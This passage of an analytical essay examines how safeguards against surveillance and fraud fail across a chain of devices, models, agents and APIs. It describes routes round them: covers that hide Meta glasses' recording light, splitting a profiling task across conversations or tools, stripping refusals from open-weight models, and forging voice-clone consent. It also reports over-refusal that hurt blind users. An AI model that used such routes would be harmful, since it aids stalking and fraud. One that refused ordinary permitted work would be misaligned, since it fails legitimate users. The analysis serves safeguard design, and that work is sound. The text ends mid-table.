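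Finally, the developer subtracts the risk that would exist if the assistant had never been released. This accounts for substitutes, provided the experts include other AI models in that baseline. The developer also keeps testing after release and promises to fix any dangerous weakness within a month.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and much of its input is expert judgement. It assumes that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. They say the case is hard to make when a small number of requests can do significant harm or when there are many routes to it. Both conditions apply to I-XRAY, where a single search was enough and nearly every part had a substitute. A promise to fix a weakness within a month does little to protect someone whose address a stranger can find within minutes. The estimate also leaves out the honest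 users whom the safeguards turn away, so a developer could meet its risk target by refusing far too much.

### Layers that fail together

If no single layer is reliable, a pipeline should use several. Bengio and colleagues argue for this with a picture of Swiss cheese slices, each with holes that the next one covers. They compare it to preventing infection with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which works every time. For AI, the layers might be a model trained to refuse, filters on its input and output, and controls outside the AI system, such as restrictions on the materials for a biological weapon.

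Suppose that three layers each stop 70% of harmful use and fail independently. Then only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% gets through. But suppose half the users can bypass all three layers. One of them might use an ordinary phone camera, a rival face search site and an open-weight model. The layers stop none of these users and still let through 2.7% of the rest, so about 51% of the harmful use gets through. These numbers are invented too, but a developer who tested the layers only on people who couldn't bypass them would report 2.7%.

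Layers can also fail together without anyone bypassing them. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the extreme case of ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail at once only one time in ten billion. If the techniques always fail under the same conditions, all ten fail at once one time in ten, and nine of them add no protection.

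Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured where real safeguards fall between these extremes. The test used 560 actions that an AI agent should not be allowed to take, such as publishing a password. Some of the safeguards were language models acting as judges, and another was a set of 174 rules that searched the text for suspicious patterns. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Had their errors been independent, they would have missed 1.1% together, but they actually missed 5.2%. The rules missed 13.4% on their own, more than either judge, yet the rules and one of those judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence would predict. (These figures count an action as caught if the safeguard sent it to a human for review.)

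So a second safeguard of a different kind can be worth more than a second copy of a better one. Yang also found that extra rules for cloud computing made the rule set more accurate on its own but caught nothing that groups of three judges had missed. Being different isn't enough either, since the standard rules missed more than half of 87 actions from areas they did not cover. Nobody in the test adapted their behaviour to get past the safeguards, as a real attacker would.

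The judges may have failed together because they share blind spots or because some cases are hard for any model, and Yang could not tell which. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that the errors of different models become more alike as the models become more capable. If that continues, in a pipeline whose safeguards are all language models, each additional one will add less protection, even if different companies make them.

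More layers also mean more false refusals, because a request has to get past every one of them. Three layers that each wrongly refuse 1% of good requests will together refuse up to 3% of them. The total can be harder to predict in real systems. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) stacked seven safeguards around an older, small model and found that they refused 83% of harmless test prompts, although their individual rates had implied 60%.

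Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses is limited, and that companies differ widely in how much they disclose. They also note that leading AI developers' safety frameworks emphasize unlawful surveillance and intimate images made without consent less than dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Evidence about face search and smart glasses therefore has to come largely from other sources.

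## Can the device refuse?

The device comes first in the chain, so a refusal there would stop everything after it. Meta's smart glasses are one attempt at this, with an unusually full public record. A small light warns bystanders when the camera is recording, and the camera locks if the glasses detect that someone has covered the light. In summer 2026, people found several ways around this lock, and Meta blocked some of them.

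### What the light signals

Meta's first camera glasses, Ray-Ban Stories, had a recording light. For the second generation, according to Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025), the company enlarged the light from 0.9 to 2 millimetres, made it blink, and added a lock that stops the camera from working while the light is covered. The light blinks briefly for a photograph and continuously for a video, and it has no off switch. Meta also considered a warning sound but decided that one loud enough for bystanders to hear at a distance was impractical (Meta, 2026).

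The warning depends on bystanders noticing the light and knowing what it means. Columbia Journalism Review reported that many people don't know what it means, and described a YouTuber who tried the glasses in public and found that people mostly couldn't tell when the glasses were recording. Hoda missed the light too. It should have been blinking when Nguyen asked him for directions, because Meta's rules treat a livestream as recording.

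A bystander who misses the light may never learn of the recording. Toluwa Omitowoju did not know that a man wearing Meta's glasses had filmed her until people she knew sent her the video, according to CBS News' *Woman covertly filmed by Meta AI smart glasses*. She estimated it had over 200,000 views. Meta has since started an advertising campaign, including billboards, to teach the public what the light means.

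### A summer of workarounds and repairs

The lock created a market for disabling the light. 404 Media's *A $60 Mod to Meta’s Ray-Bans Disables Its Privacy-Protecting Recording Light* described a hobbyist who did this for a small fee and had customers around the country. By June 2026 he had many competitors. Siddiqui (2026), in *Modders are turning Ray-Ban Meta glasses into spy gear*, summarised an investigation by the journalist Joanna Stern, who found people charging $50 to $100 to destroy the light. They had advertised in at least 30 US states, with more than two dozen listings in New York and New Jersey.

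The altered glasses looked almost exactly like ordinary ones. They recorded normally because the lock blocked recording when the light was covered, but not when it was destroyed. Many customers wanted to film themselves flirting with strangers and post the videos. Others were journalists working in dangerous places, or people who found the blinking annoying. Meta removed thousands of advertisements for the service, but new ones appeared with different keywords.

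In July Meta released an update that disables the camera on its smart glasses if they detect damage to the privacy light. Sweezy (2026) confirmed in *Meta Smart Glasses Update Targets Privacy LED Tampering To Thwart Secret Recordings* that the update was mandatory. Owners who cover the light can resume filming once they uncover it, but those who destroy it lose the camera permanently.

At the end of that month, a reporter tested the updated glasses with cheap covers sold online as "privacy" accessories. Engadget's *A $2 sticker let me bypass the Meta Glasses' anti-creep feature* reports that one cover made the light undetectable outdoors, though someone looking closely or from an angle could still see a little light. The glasses never gave a warning. Because the covers leave the light intact, the cover defeated the older lock for covered lights, and the test didn't involve the new lock for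 damaged ones. That difference hardly mattered to someone who wanted to film secretly, since a cover for about $2 could now replace a job that had cost at least $50 in June.

Another, simpler flaw was that the glasses checked for a covered light only when the wearer started filming, so covering it afterwards did not stop the recording. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Meta Glasses Users Are Getting Their Cameras Bricked After Tampering With LED* that a CBS reporter had used this flaw in August, after the July update. On August 27, Alex Himel, the Meta vice president in charge of the glasses, announced a fix that stops the camera if someone covers the light during a recording. Schenck (2026) compared the flaw in *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* to an old trick with the first PlayStation, which checked that a disc was genuine only at startup, so owners could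 swap in a copy afterwards.

The repair requires the glasses to keep checking the light throughout a recording. Each check uses battery power, and the time between checks determines how much someone can film before the camera stops (Kuo, 2026, *Meta Moved Its Capture LED Check From the Start of a Recording*). Meta has not published that interval or its detection method, or said whether all its models behave the same way. The evidence that the August repair works comes from Meta. More frequent checks would not help against a cover that the glasses can't detect. According to Kashif (2026), in *Meta Releases New 'Audio-Only' Glasses To Combat Privacy Concerns*, Meta was updating its older models again in late September to make the light harder to hide.

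### How much tampering did the updates stop?

Meta said that owners had tampered with fewer than one in 1,000 of all the glasses it had sold (Capelouto, 2026, *Meta disables cameras on thousands of tampered smart glasses*). Its partner EssilorLuxottica sold seven million pairs in 2025 alone, so this could still mean several thousand tampered pairs. Meta also said that businesses offering to tamper with the light had shut down (CBS News, *Meta says AI glasses fix stops users from secretly recording others*).

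The July update probably hurt that trade, since its customers would now lose their cameras. But Meta can count only the tampering it detects, so it would count an owner using one of the covers from Engadget's trial as an honest user. The figure also compares tamperers with all owners, most of whom presumably never want to film anyone secretly. If one owner in 500 wanted to, a tampering rate of one in 1,000 would mean that half of them had tampered. A better measure would be the share of people trying to film secretly who give up.

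Himel argued that the effort people have to make to get around the protections shows that they are working, though he also told Capelouto, "I don't think we'll ever be done." Kuo disputed his argument because sticking on a cover is much easier than destroying a component. On the available evidence, the lock fails against covers, and only Meta's own statements support the claim that it works when the light is damaged.

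Part of the difficulty is that the wearer owns the device and can experiment on it for as long as they like. Kuo thinks Meta needs new hardware, and describes an Apple patent application for playing a recording signal through a secure audio chip and using a separate microphone to confirm that it sounded. This would make the signal harder to suppress, but Apple has not released a product that works this way.

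### Filming with the light off

People don't always have to tamper with the light to use the camera without it. Kimery (2026), in *Meta’s smart glasses privacy defense falters when AI can use camera*, reported in September that the glasses' AI features can analyse the wearer's surroundings while the light stays off. Meta had explained this policy over a year earlier in *Bystander Privacy*. The light comes on when the wearer livestreams or takes photos or video to keep, but not when they ask the AI to translate a menu or find their keys. The exception is the model launched in 2023, which is designed to turn on the light whenever the camera is in use.

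Meta's reason is that people would stop noticing a light that blinked all the time. This is plausible, and Meta says that it protects bystanders in other ways when the light is off, such as by removing key identifying information. But the policy makes the warning depend on whether the wearer can keep the picture. Many people would rather appear in the background of a stranger's holiday video than have software look them up from a picture that it then deletes. Biometric Update's *AI glasses reveal widening gap between Meta’s privacy safeguards and AI ambitions* observes that a system can extract sensitive information from video without storing it. Under Meta's policy, the light could stay off while a built-in face recognition feature such as NameTag is running.

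The same article discusses a Financial Times report on a "super sensing" prototype, which would record sound continuously and take a photograph every few seconds. Meta executives reportedly considered leaving the light off for this prototype too. Meta has not announced plans to sell such glasses.

Leaving the light off for some uses of the camera may also make other uses easier to hide. Privacy Guides' *The Next Version of Meta's AI Glasses Will Activate the Camera* (2026) explains that many laptops have a light wired so that the camera can't run without it. If the glasses can run the camera with the light off, an attacker might find a way to record that way. Wiring the light and camera together would prevent this, but it would not stop anyone from covering the light.

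### A holiday film and a face search

The students who built I-XRAY did not need to tamper with their glasses. The same camera and light turn on whether the wearer is filming a crowded beach or collecting faces to search for. The lock responds to the condition of the light, which doesn't indicate how the wearer will use the pictures.

The light may still protect people by giving them a chance to object or turn away. But a face search needs only one clear picture, so the bystander has very little time to react. The wearer can also switch to another camera, as the builders of I-XRAY pointed out. The lock causes honest wearers little trouble. It is probably hardest on people with a good reason to record secretly, such as the journalists among Siddiqui's examples, and perhaps on owners who break the light by accident.

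Even if glasses could recognise a face search, some of those searches would be legitimate. Blind people use Meta's glasses to read menus, and Himel told Capelouto that people with disabilities often request facial recognition, though Meta is not planning to offer it now. A blind person who wants to know which friend has just entered the room needs much the same function as a stalker. The device could distinguish the two uses if it compared faces only with those of people who had agreed to it, but the safeguard would then depend on a list of consenting people, not on the camera.

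Meta now also sells audio-only glasses. They have no camera, so the wearer can't take photos or video, even of a holiday, and no sticker or software can change that. Anyone who wants a camera can buy the other model.

### Laws about the light

Siddiqui notes that Americans do not commit a crime just by modifying their own glasses, although secretly recording someone with them may be one. Lawmakers in two states have tried to change this. California's SB 1130, by state senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, would have required wearable devices sold from 2028 to have a light, sound or other signal prominent enough to alert a reasonable person nearby that they were recording. Sataua (2026) reports in *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules* that the bill would also have prohibited disabling the signal and targeted technology designed to do so. It would have made it a crime to record people without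 explicit consent in shops, offices and other places of business where they reasonably expect privacy. Violations could have brought up to a year in jail and a $1,500 fine.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2026. He agreed that reports of invasive recording "demand a legislative response" but objected that the bill could cover smartwatches and other everyday devices, causing "significant confusion and unintended consequences". He also argued that it duplicated existing laws against recording people in private places or confidential conversations. A trade association whose members include Meta and Google had opposed the bill on similar grounds.

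Newsom's first objection, about breadth, is reasonable, but if the rules covered only glasses, someone could avoid them by switching to a camera in a watch or a brooch. The broader rules would have covered those substitutes too.

Pennsylvania's House Bill 2603, introduced by Joe Ciresi, would ban the manufacture and sale of wearable recording devices that have no visible indicator. It would also prohibit using a second device to block the indicator and, with few exceptions, recording anyone without their specific permission. Littlechild (2026), in *New Proposed Law Aims To Put A Recording Light*, reported that the bill was waiting for a committee's decision in June. Sataua writes that a Pennsylvania House committee advanced a bill on recording indicators in October, which may be the same bill. The bill Sataua describes would also prohibit devices from using biometric data to identify anyone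 but their user.

The bans on blocking the light could be useful even if police rarely caught a wearer, because sellers of covers advertise openly and are easier to find. The biometric rule goes further, since it prohibits a use instead of requiring a warning. It seems to apply to face recognition built into glasses. I-XRAY might fall outside it, because the glasses only supplied the picture and a website compared the faces.

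### Why copiers refuse banknotes

Some machines refuse a specific use. For example, many colour copiers will not copy banknotes. In 2002 the computer scientist Markus Kuhn identified one of the marks that trigger this refusal, a pattern of five small rings that many central banks print on their notes. The following year Adobe added a banknote detector to Photoshop, using software from a group of central banks. The computer scientist Steven Murdoch found that this detector responded to something other than the rings.

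A device can easily refuse to copy banknotes because their designers want machines to recognise them. Central banks can add a hidden mark to every note and give the detector to many manufacturers, so that a customer can't avoid it just by changing brands. The device also needs very little information about the user's purpose, because hardly anyone has a good reason to make a realistic, full-size copy of a banknote. Artists and designers do run into the refusal, though, when preparing lawful pictures of money.

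| | Camera lock on Meta's glasses | Banknote detection |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the refusal | A covered or damaged light | Marks that central banks add to their notes |
| What this reveals about the purpose | Almost nothing | A good deal, since few people need a realistic copy |
| How people can avoid it | A cover that the glasses don't detect, or another camera | A machine or program without the detector |
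| Legitimate use it prevents | Secret recording for a good reason | Some lawful artwork and design |

Banknote detection has been in use for more than two decades, but it hasn't stopped people from printing counterfeits. According to the US Secret Service, digital printers produced less than 1% of the counterfeit money recovered in the United States in 1995, and nearly 60% in 2013. Many counterfeiters had clearly found equipment or software that let them print notes. The detectors may still have stopped a large number of casual attempts. Home printers became much better and more common over the same period, so the total might have been higher without detection, but these figures can't show whether it would have been. The refusal may have survived mainly because it burdens manufacturers and honest customers so little. It is also backed up by other barriers, since a counterfeiter still has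 to imitate the paper and get the note past a cashier.

Faces carry no such mark. A camera can easily detect a face, and many do so to focus, but a camera that refused whenever it detected one would refuse every portrait.

### Safeguards in AI chips

Some researchers want to put safeguards into another kind of device, the specialised chips that train and run large AI models. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that such chips store occasional snapshots of a model during training, so that inspectors could later check whether its developer had described the training truthfully. Other proposals would have chips confirm their approximate location by timing signals to known computers, or stop working unless the owner renews a licence. Such chips could detect where they are, how many other chips they are connected to, roughly how much computing they have done, and whether their software has an approved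 digital signature. This might help a government enforce export rules or limits on very large training runs. But a chip performs the same kinds of calculation whether a language model is processing web pages about a lost cousin or about a stranger on a train platform. I-XRAY also used a model that someone else had already trained, and sending it a few questions would take far too little computing to stand out. Like the glasses, the chips would be in the possession of owners who might have a strong reason to tamper with them.

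## Can the foundation model refuse?

Unlike a camera, a foundation model usually receives a request in words, and its developer can train it to refuse some requests. OpenAI had trained a model to refuse to identify strangers in photographs, a task close to what I-XRAY did, about a year before the students released their video.

### Naming a face

The model was GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could analyse pictures as well as text. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a report on the model's safety tests, describes how the company tested whether the model would refuse to identify people in photographs. OpenAI used photographs of celebrities and members of Congress from public datasets, and pictures of employees to represent private people. It found that it could get the model to refuse more than 98% of these requests and bring its accuracy down to 0%.

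In OpenAI's accuracy tests, the model had to pick the right answer from five options, so random guessing would have scored about 20%. Its score of zero suggests that it declined to choose, whether or not it could identify the people.

OpenAI also trained GPT-4V to refuse "ungrounded inferences" about people, meaning conclusions that neither the picture nor the user's text supports. For example, if a user uploads a photograph of a woman and asks what job she has, the model should not guess. OpenAI also tested whether users could get around refusals by putting forbidden written requests in screenshots, since a filter that scans the user's text can't read words inside a picture. The model and a separate refusal system together refused all of these requests.

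All these figures come from OpenAI, and none shows what would happen if people adjusted their approach after each failed attempt. OpenAI called its refusals about people "fairly broad but imperfect". It later trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by voice as well, according to an extract from that model's system card on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies.

### What blind users lost

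Blind people were the first to notice the drawback of having the foundation model refuse. Be My Eyes, which makes tools for people with impaired vision, used GPT-4V in an app that describes photographs taken on the user's phone. The trial began in March 2023 with nearly 200 testers. By September there were 16,000, and they requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

When a photograph had a person in it, OpenAI's system sometimes blurred the face or left it out of the description. In *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), Be My Eyes told users that this was for privacy and warned that the app might refuse to process some pictures. This frustrated testers, who wanted to check their own appearance, follow social media and enjoy family photographs. OpenAI's system card quotes one who valued descriptions of relatives who had died.

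Be My Eyes wanted the model to describe faces, giving blind people the information that a sighted person gets by looking around. It stressed that it was not asking the model to identify people, which it said raised complicated legal issues. OpenAI responded that it was designing a way to describe people's features without naming them, and that it hoped one day to let blind users identify people too.

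So the early safeguard blocked much more than it needed to. Having the model refuse only to name people removes much of the problem, but it still doesn't help a blind person who wants to know which friend has just come in. Refusals also affect blind users much more than sighted ones. If the model won't describe a friend's face, a sighted user can look at the picture, while a blind user may have to ask someone else.

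### Where later models stand

Some current limits are rules for customers. An April 2026 version of Anthropic's usage policy, copied by ConductAtlas, forbids customers from collecting private information without permission, including non-public contact details and biometric data such as facial recognition. Anthropic's announcement *Updating our Usage Policy* also forbids them from using biometric data to infer someone's race or religious beliefs.

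I-XRAY as a whole would probably have broken such a rule because of the face search. It is less clear whether the language model's step would have. The model read public web pages, and the home addresses came from a public directory, so the addresses may not count as "non-public contact details". A rule also can't stop anyone until a model applies it to a request or an employee applies it to an account.

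Developers' own reports give only a general picture of how models behave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test with forbidden requests that combine pictures and text. Astra, then the company's most capable public model, generally gave safer responses than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That result covers several kinds of harm, including hate, so a model could improve on it without becoming more careful about strangers' faces.

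*MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, comes closer. It examined whether more than 50 models could link scattered information to one person. To avoid exposing real people, it used 40 invented ones, each with ten images and a written description, with details such as addresses and travel. Some questions asked whether different pictures showed the same person. Others required several steps, for example from a face to a location and from there to an identity. The results for six of the models on these linking tasks were as follows.

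| Model | Correct overall | Correct when it answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (open-weight) | 87% | 88% | 1% |
| Llama 4 (open-weight) | 84% | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini Flash | 83% | 87% | 4% |
| QvQ-72B (open-weight) | 63% | 70% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 92% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 91% | 45% |

The two OpenAI models had the lowest overall scores but the highest scores on the questions they answered, so their low totals come almost entirely from refusals. Google's model refused about a tenth as often. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 81% overall. The test counts a refusal as a failure, so Claude can have refused at most about a fifth of the questions.

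GPT-5 also refused more often when it reasoned longer, declining 30% of the questions at the lowest reasoning setting, 50% at the middle one and 68% at the highest. One explanation is that longer reasoning makes a model more likely to notice what a request would accomplish as a whole. But Claude Sonnet 4's scores changed little with more reasoning, and Qwen3-VL became slightly better at linking people to their information. Extra reasoning probably leads to more refusals only if training has given the model a reason to refuse.

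The refusals also varied by language. At the middle setting, GPT-5 refused 56% of questions in Chinese and 43% in English, while Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision refused 28% and 8%. Telling GPT-5 to link the evidence step by step raised its score from 52% to 57%. This was a mild intervention, and Sun and colleagues did not try stronger methods. GPT-5's refusals were unreliable even before anyone tried to get around them, since it answered about half of the questions at its middle setting. These results don't contradict OpenAI's 98%, because the invented people had no real names for a model to reveal and the models all date from 2025 or earlier. But no outside test has confirmed the 98%.

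### The same refusal counted as a fault

In *MMPB*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) assumed the opposite, that people want an assistant to recognise those close to them. In their test, the user introduces someone to the model with two reference pictures or a short description. The user then shows the model a new picture and asks whether that person is in it, or which activity that person would enjoy. They tested 23 models, using pets and belongings as well as people.

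Closed models, whose makers keep the weights private, did a little better than open-weight models with animals and objects but worse with people. They averaged 69% on recognising a person, compared with 74% for open-weight models, and 37% on questions about what the person would like, compared with 53%.

Refusals were part of the reason. In the worst case, a model evaded 2,237 of the 7,501 questions about people, or 30%. Every closed model except Google's Gemini evaded some of them. The count is rough because it relies on phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "Unknown", and "Unknown" may sometimes have been an honest answer. It also misses some evasions, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet often described the picture instead of refusing. Most of the people in the test were film characters, so a model may have been reacting to a famous actor's face, and holiday photos might have caused fewer refusals.

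The two tests score much the same behaviour in opposite ways. *MultiPriv* treats matching two pictures of one person as a step towards exposing them and counts a refusal as protection, whereas *MMPB* treats it as a service the user has asked for and counts a refusal as a failure. Gemini looks careless in the first test and helpful in the second because it rarely refused in either. The pictures don't show whether the user is a friend or a stalker, which is the same missing context that makes phishing emails hard to refuse. A user who introduced the person could still be a stalker, because stalkers can supply reference pictures too.

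Some false refusals protect nobody. The *OpenAI Content Policy Misapplication Archive*, a user's collection on OpenAI's forum, describes someone who asked ChatGPT about the figure in a famous religious artwork. ChatGPT replied that it would not identify real people, "including religious or historical figures". This is a single anecdote, but it's the kind of mistake to expect from a refusal triggered by a face.

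### Why I-XRAY would have got through

Even if the students' language model had always refused to name a face, in every language, it would not have refused them, because it received only the text of the pages that PimEyes had found, not the face itself.

The refusal to make ungrounded inferences would not have applied either, because the students supplied pages that stated or implied the names and occupations the model inferred. The refusal about faces did not cover any request in I-XRAY, so raising its rate from 98% to 100% would not have affected the system.

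The model could have stopped the students at this layer only by refusing the family historian too. Its host could instead have deleted names from the pages before the model read them. *Contrastive Privacy* (Bissias, Bagdasarian and Levine, 2026) tested how well software can do this, using 1,841 emails from the energy company Enron that mentioned its former chairman, Ken Lay. The researchers set four commonly available programs to remove everything they detected as personal. Three still left his name in at least one email. The fourth removed it from the emails the researchers singled out but left other facts that identified him. Perfect deletion would have stopped the students, but it would also have made the pages useless to anyone with a good reason to read about a person.

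The refusal to name faces may still be worth keeping, because it means that anyone who wants to identify a stranger has to find a specialised service such as PimEyes and usually pay for it. Without the refusal, a chatbot that millions of people already use could identify, for free, anyone whose picture it had learned.

### Refusing and not being able to

GPT-5 answered 91% of the *MultiPriv* questions correctly when it didn't refuse, so it had the ability even though it sometimes refused to use it. If a model's weights are open, a user can remove the refusals and use the ability. A developer who wants to release a model's weights therefore has a reason to leave the ability out.

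The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026, followed by the model's weights in November. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, reported that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training text and from the exercises it later practised on. The company wanted to keep the model's general coding skills.

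Moonshot then measured the effect on its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. A similar version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the 57-percentage-point gain the new model would otherwise have made over Kimi K3.

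Moonshot's stated goal was only to avoid publishing a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By Moonshot's count, a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test. The uncut version would have beaten that score and the released version did not. The cuts therefore achieved Moonshot's goal, at least relative to that rival, though they did not make the model poor at hacking.

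AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports cyber trials by the British government's AI Security Institute on three simulated networks. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June, although neither completed the hardest network. No open-weight model had reached this level before. In July, the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, had placed Kimi K3 well below the leading models of the time, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Five months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with a closed model from June, even though its developer had tried to hold it back.

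The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the older model had helped with offensive tasks without objecting. AISI found that K3.1 Pro did not refuse either.

The cuts probably achieved so little because hacking overlaps with ordinary programming. Someone who understands a program well enough to repair a flaw already knows most of what they need to exploit it. Removal should work better for facts that little else depends on. For instance, a developer could exclude photographs that appear with private people's names from the training material, so that the model would not learn to recognise those people.

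I-XRAY's language model needed no such knowledge, since PimEyes supplied the match. The model only had to read a page and identify the person it was about. That ability overlaps with ordinary use even more than hacking does, because any model that can summarise a news story has it, and a language model without it could do very little.

### An agent that sees the goal

An AI agent can connect the parts of a chain itself, as the students' software did. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) describes models that can crop a picture, search the web and run code while reasoning about a single question. A user could give such an agent a photograph of someone and ask where that person lives. The agent would then have the face, the name and the address, along with the request that connects them.

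No company in the I-XRAY chain was in such a good position to refuse. Many people have a good reason to look up a name on a web page, but few need to get from an unknown face to a home address. Someone who finds a lost camera or a journalist trying to identify an attacker in a video might, but both could usually manage without an address. The whole request, like a banknote on a photocopier, is fairly easy to recognise and has few legitimate uses. Refusing it would barely affect recruiters and family historians, because they start with a name.

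Isak and Dressman found some evidence, using split-up tasks, that models refuse more when they have more context. GPT-5's behaviour at its highest reasoning setting also suggests this.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra as an agent, judging the actions it took as well as its final reply. Astra avoided harmful actions more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol, including when users wanted help with fraud or planning a violent attack. It also improved on tests about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message revealed the user's intent but the whole conversation could. OpenAI chose difficult examples for these tests, many based on real conversations that earlier models had handled badly.

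But these results come from the developer and concern other harms, so they don't establish that Astra would refuse to compile a profile of a private person. *MultiPriv* doesn't cover this either, and Sun and colleagues say that agents which collect data need their own tests. An agent that reliably refuses to help with fraud might treat an address search as routine. A useful test would give agents working search tools and photographs of consenting volunteers, and include legitimate requests to count false refusals.

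### Hidden goals and downloaded models

The agent's advantage depends on the user handing over the whole task. A stalker can say that the woman in the photograph is an old friend, and the agent has no way to check. Even if the agent always refuses to find an address from a face, the stalker can identify her with PimEyes first and give the agent only her name. The request then looks the same as one from someone trying to find a lost cousin.

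Another way to hide the goal is to ask for each step in a separate conversation. OpenAI has a safeguard against this, called safety context, that combines warning signs from different conversations, but it can't include a search made on another company's website. Somebody could also have a coding agent write software like the students', which gave each tool only its part of the job.

Most people probably wouldn't go to this trouble. Many who would look up a stranger if it took one sentence might not bother if it took an evening, so an agent's refusal could stop a lot of them. A refusal would matter most for smart glasses with a built-in agent, because the wearer would otherwise only have to ask.

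A more determined person can download a model. Qwen3-VL, which refused 1% of the linking questions in *MultiPriv*, comes in several sizes. The version with 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) did almost as well on this task as the one with 32 billion, scoring 87.1% compared with 87.4%. A model of the smaller size can run on a good laptop, where no company sees the requests. To find a stranger's address, it would still have to connect to a face search site and a people directory on other companies' computers.

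## Can the API provider refuse?

An API provider keeps the model on its own computers, so users can't remove its refusals as they can with an open-weight model. The provider also knows which account sent each request, and often who paid for it.

Voice cloning gives the provider another advantage. Every request includes a recording of the person who might object, so the provider can ask for proof that this person agrees. Most voice cloning companies offer a website as well as an API, but because they run the model themselves, they can put the same check in front of both.

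### From a short clip to a cloned voice

A user opens an account and uploads a sample of someone speaking. Speechify, a service that reads text aloud, accepts clips as short as five seconds, according to the *Draft Complaint* (2026) that the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, addressed to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. Software then turns the sample into a voiceprint, a string of numbers that describes how the person sounds. When the user types some text, a model trained on many people's speech reads it out, using the voiceprint to imitate the sampled voice. The user can download the result as an ordinary audio file.

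This quick method is often called an instant clone. For a "professional" clone, the company also retrains the model on a longer recording, which takes more time but usually gives a closer likeness.

People use voice clones to narrate audiobooks, dub films, correct mistakes in recordings, and speak again after losing their voice to illness. But a scammer can use one to call someone's grandmother in that person's voice and beg for bail money. The API provider can see the account, the voice sample and the text, but it doesn't hear the call.

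### Asking the speaker

The simplest consent check is a box that users tick to declare they have the right to clone the voice. The company learns almost nothing from it, since a fraudster will tick it too.

A better check asks the speaker to read out a sentence. Software transcribes the recording to confirm the words, then compares its voiceprint with that of the sample. A common measure for two voiceprints *a* and *b* is

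similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|),

which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. The company accepts the pair if the similarity is above some threshold. A high threshold turns away honest speakers who have a cold or a bad microphone, while a low one lets in people who merely sound alike.

The comparison shows only whether the same voice made both recordings, so the company doesn't need a database of voices to identify the speaker. It also doesn't have to guess what the user wants the clone for. Consent is a fairly good proxy for a legitimate purpose, because a fraudster will seldom get a victim's grandson to read the sentence. The proxy can still fail, for example when a narrator who agreed to an audiobook later hears the clone in an advertisement.

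The other weakness is that someone could forge consent by having a clone made elsewhere read the consent sentence. The recording would match the sample because the clone imitates the same voice. But anyone who can do this already has a working clone, and needs a second service only if it is better or cheaper.

A spoken check takes most users a minute, but it is a far greater obstacle for people who can no longer speak. When OpenAI tested its voice-cloning model, doctors in Rhode Island used it to restore the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour, working from a video she had recorded for a school project. A strict rule that the speaker must read a new sentence clearly would shut out patients like her unless the company made exceptions.

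### Checks that don't involve the speaker

Some companies also compare samples with a list of voices that nobody may clone. ElevenLabs, one of the best-known cloning companies, introduced such a list after someone used its tools for the fake Biden robocall of 2024. Journalists soon got past it, as 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* reported. The company has kept expanding the list, but even a perfect list of politicians and celebrities would not protect a student whose cloned voice is used to call their grandparents. Covering everyone would require a database of everyone's voiceprints, which would itself be dangerous.

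Identity and payment checks tell the provider something about the user. Fortune (2024) reported that ElevenLabs already required a payment card for cloning at the time of the robocall, and that it banned the account responsible. Voters had already received the calls by then. A card or a verified name mainly helps investigators afterwards, though it may deter people who would misuse a clone on impulse. Someone with a stolen card can pass the payment check without revealing their identity.

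The company can also read the text before generating the audio, and the words may reveal the purpose. Few people have a legitimate reason to make a cloned voice say "I'm in jail" and ask for $5,000 by wire transfer. A bank making a training video might, and an employee could review that request. But the clone doesn't have to ask for the money. In several of the calls that members described to Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, the relative's voice said little and another person did most of the talking. One woman heard what sounded like her daughter crying before someone posing as an officer took over. Dividing the call this way is a form of decomposition, and it would have left the company only a few harmless words to screen.

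Hidden watermarks let a detector recognise later that an audio clip is artificial, but they don't block any requests to generate it. They are useful to a newsroom checking a recording of a politician, but a frightened grandparent won't run a detector during a call. Like account records, watermarks help most when the audio is public and someone has time to examine it.

### Six products, one borrowed voice

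Consumer Reports tested these checks in March 2025. Brookman (2025) explains in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, that the testers chose six free or cheap products with differing safeguards. They tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice from publicly available audio. NBC Miami gives more detail on how the two stricter products fared.

| Product | Consent check | Result | Needed to start |
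|---|---|---|---|
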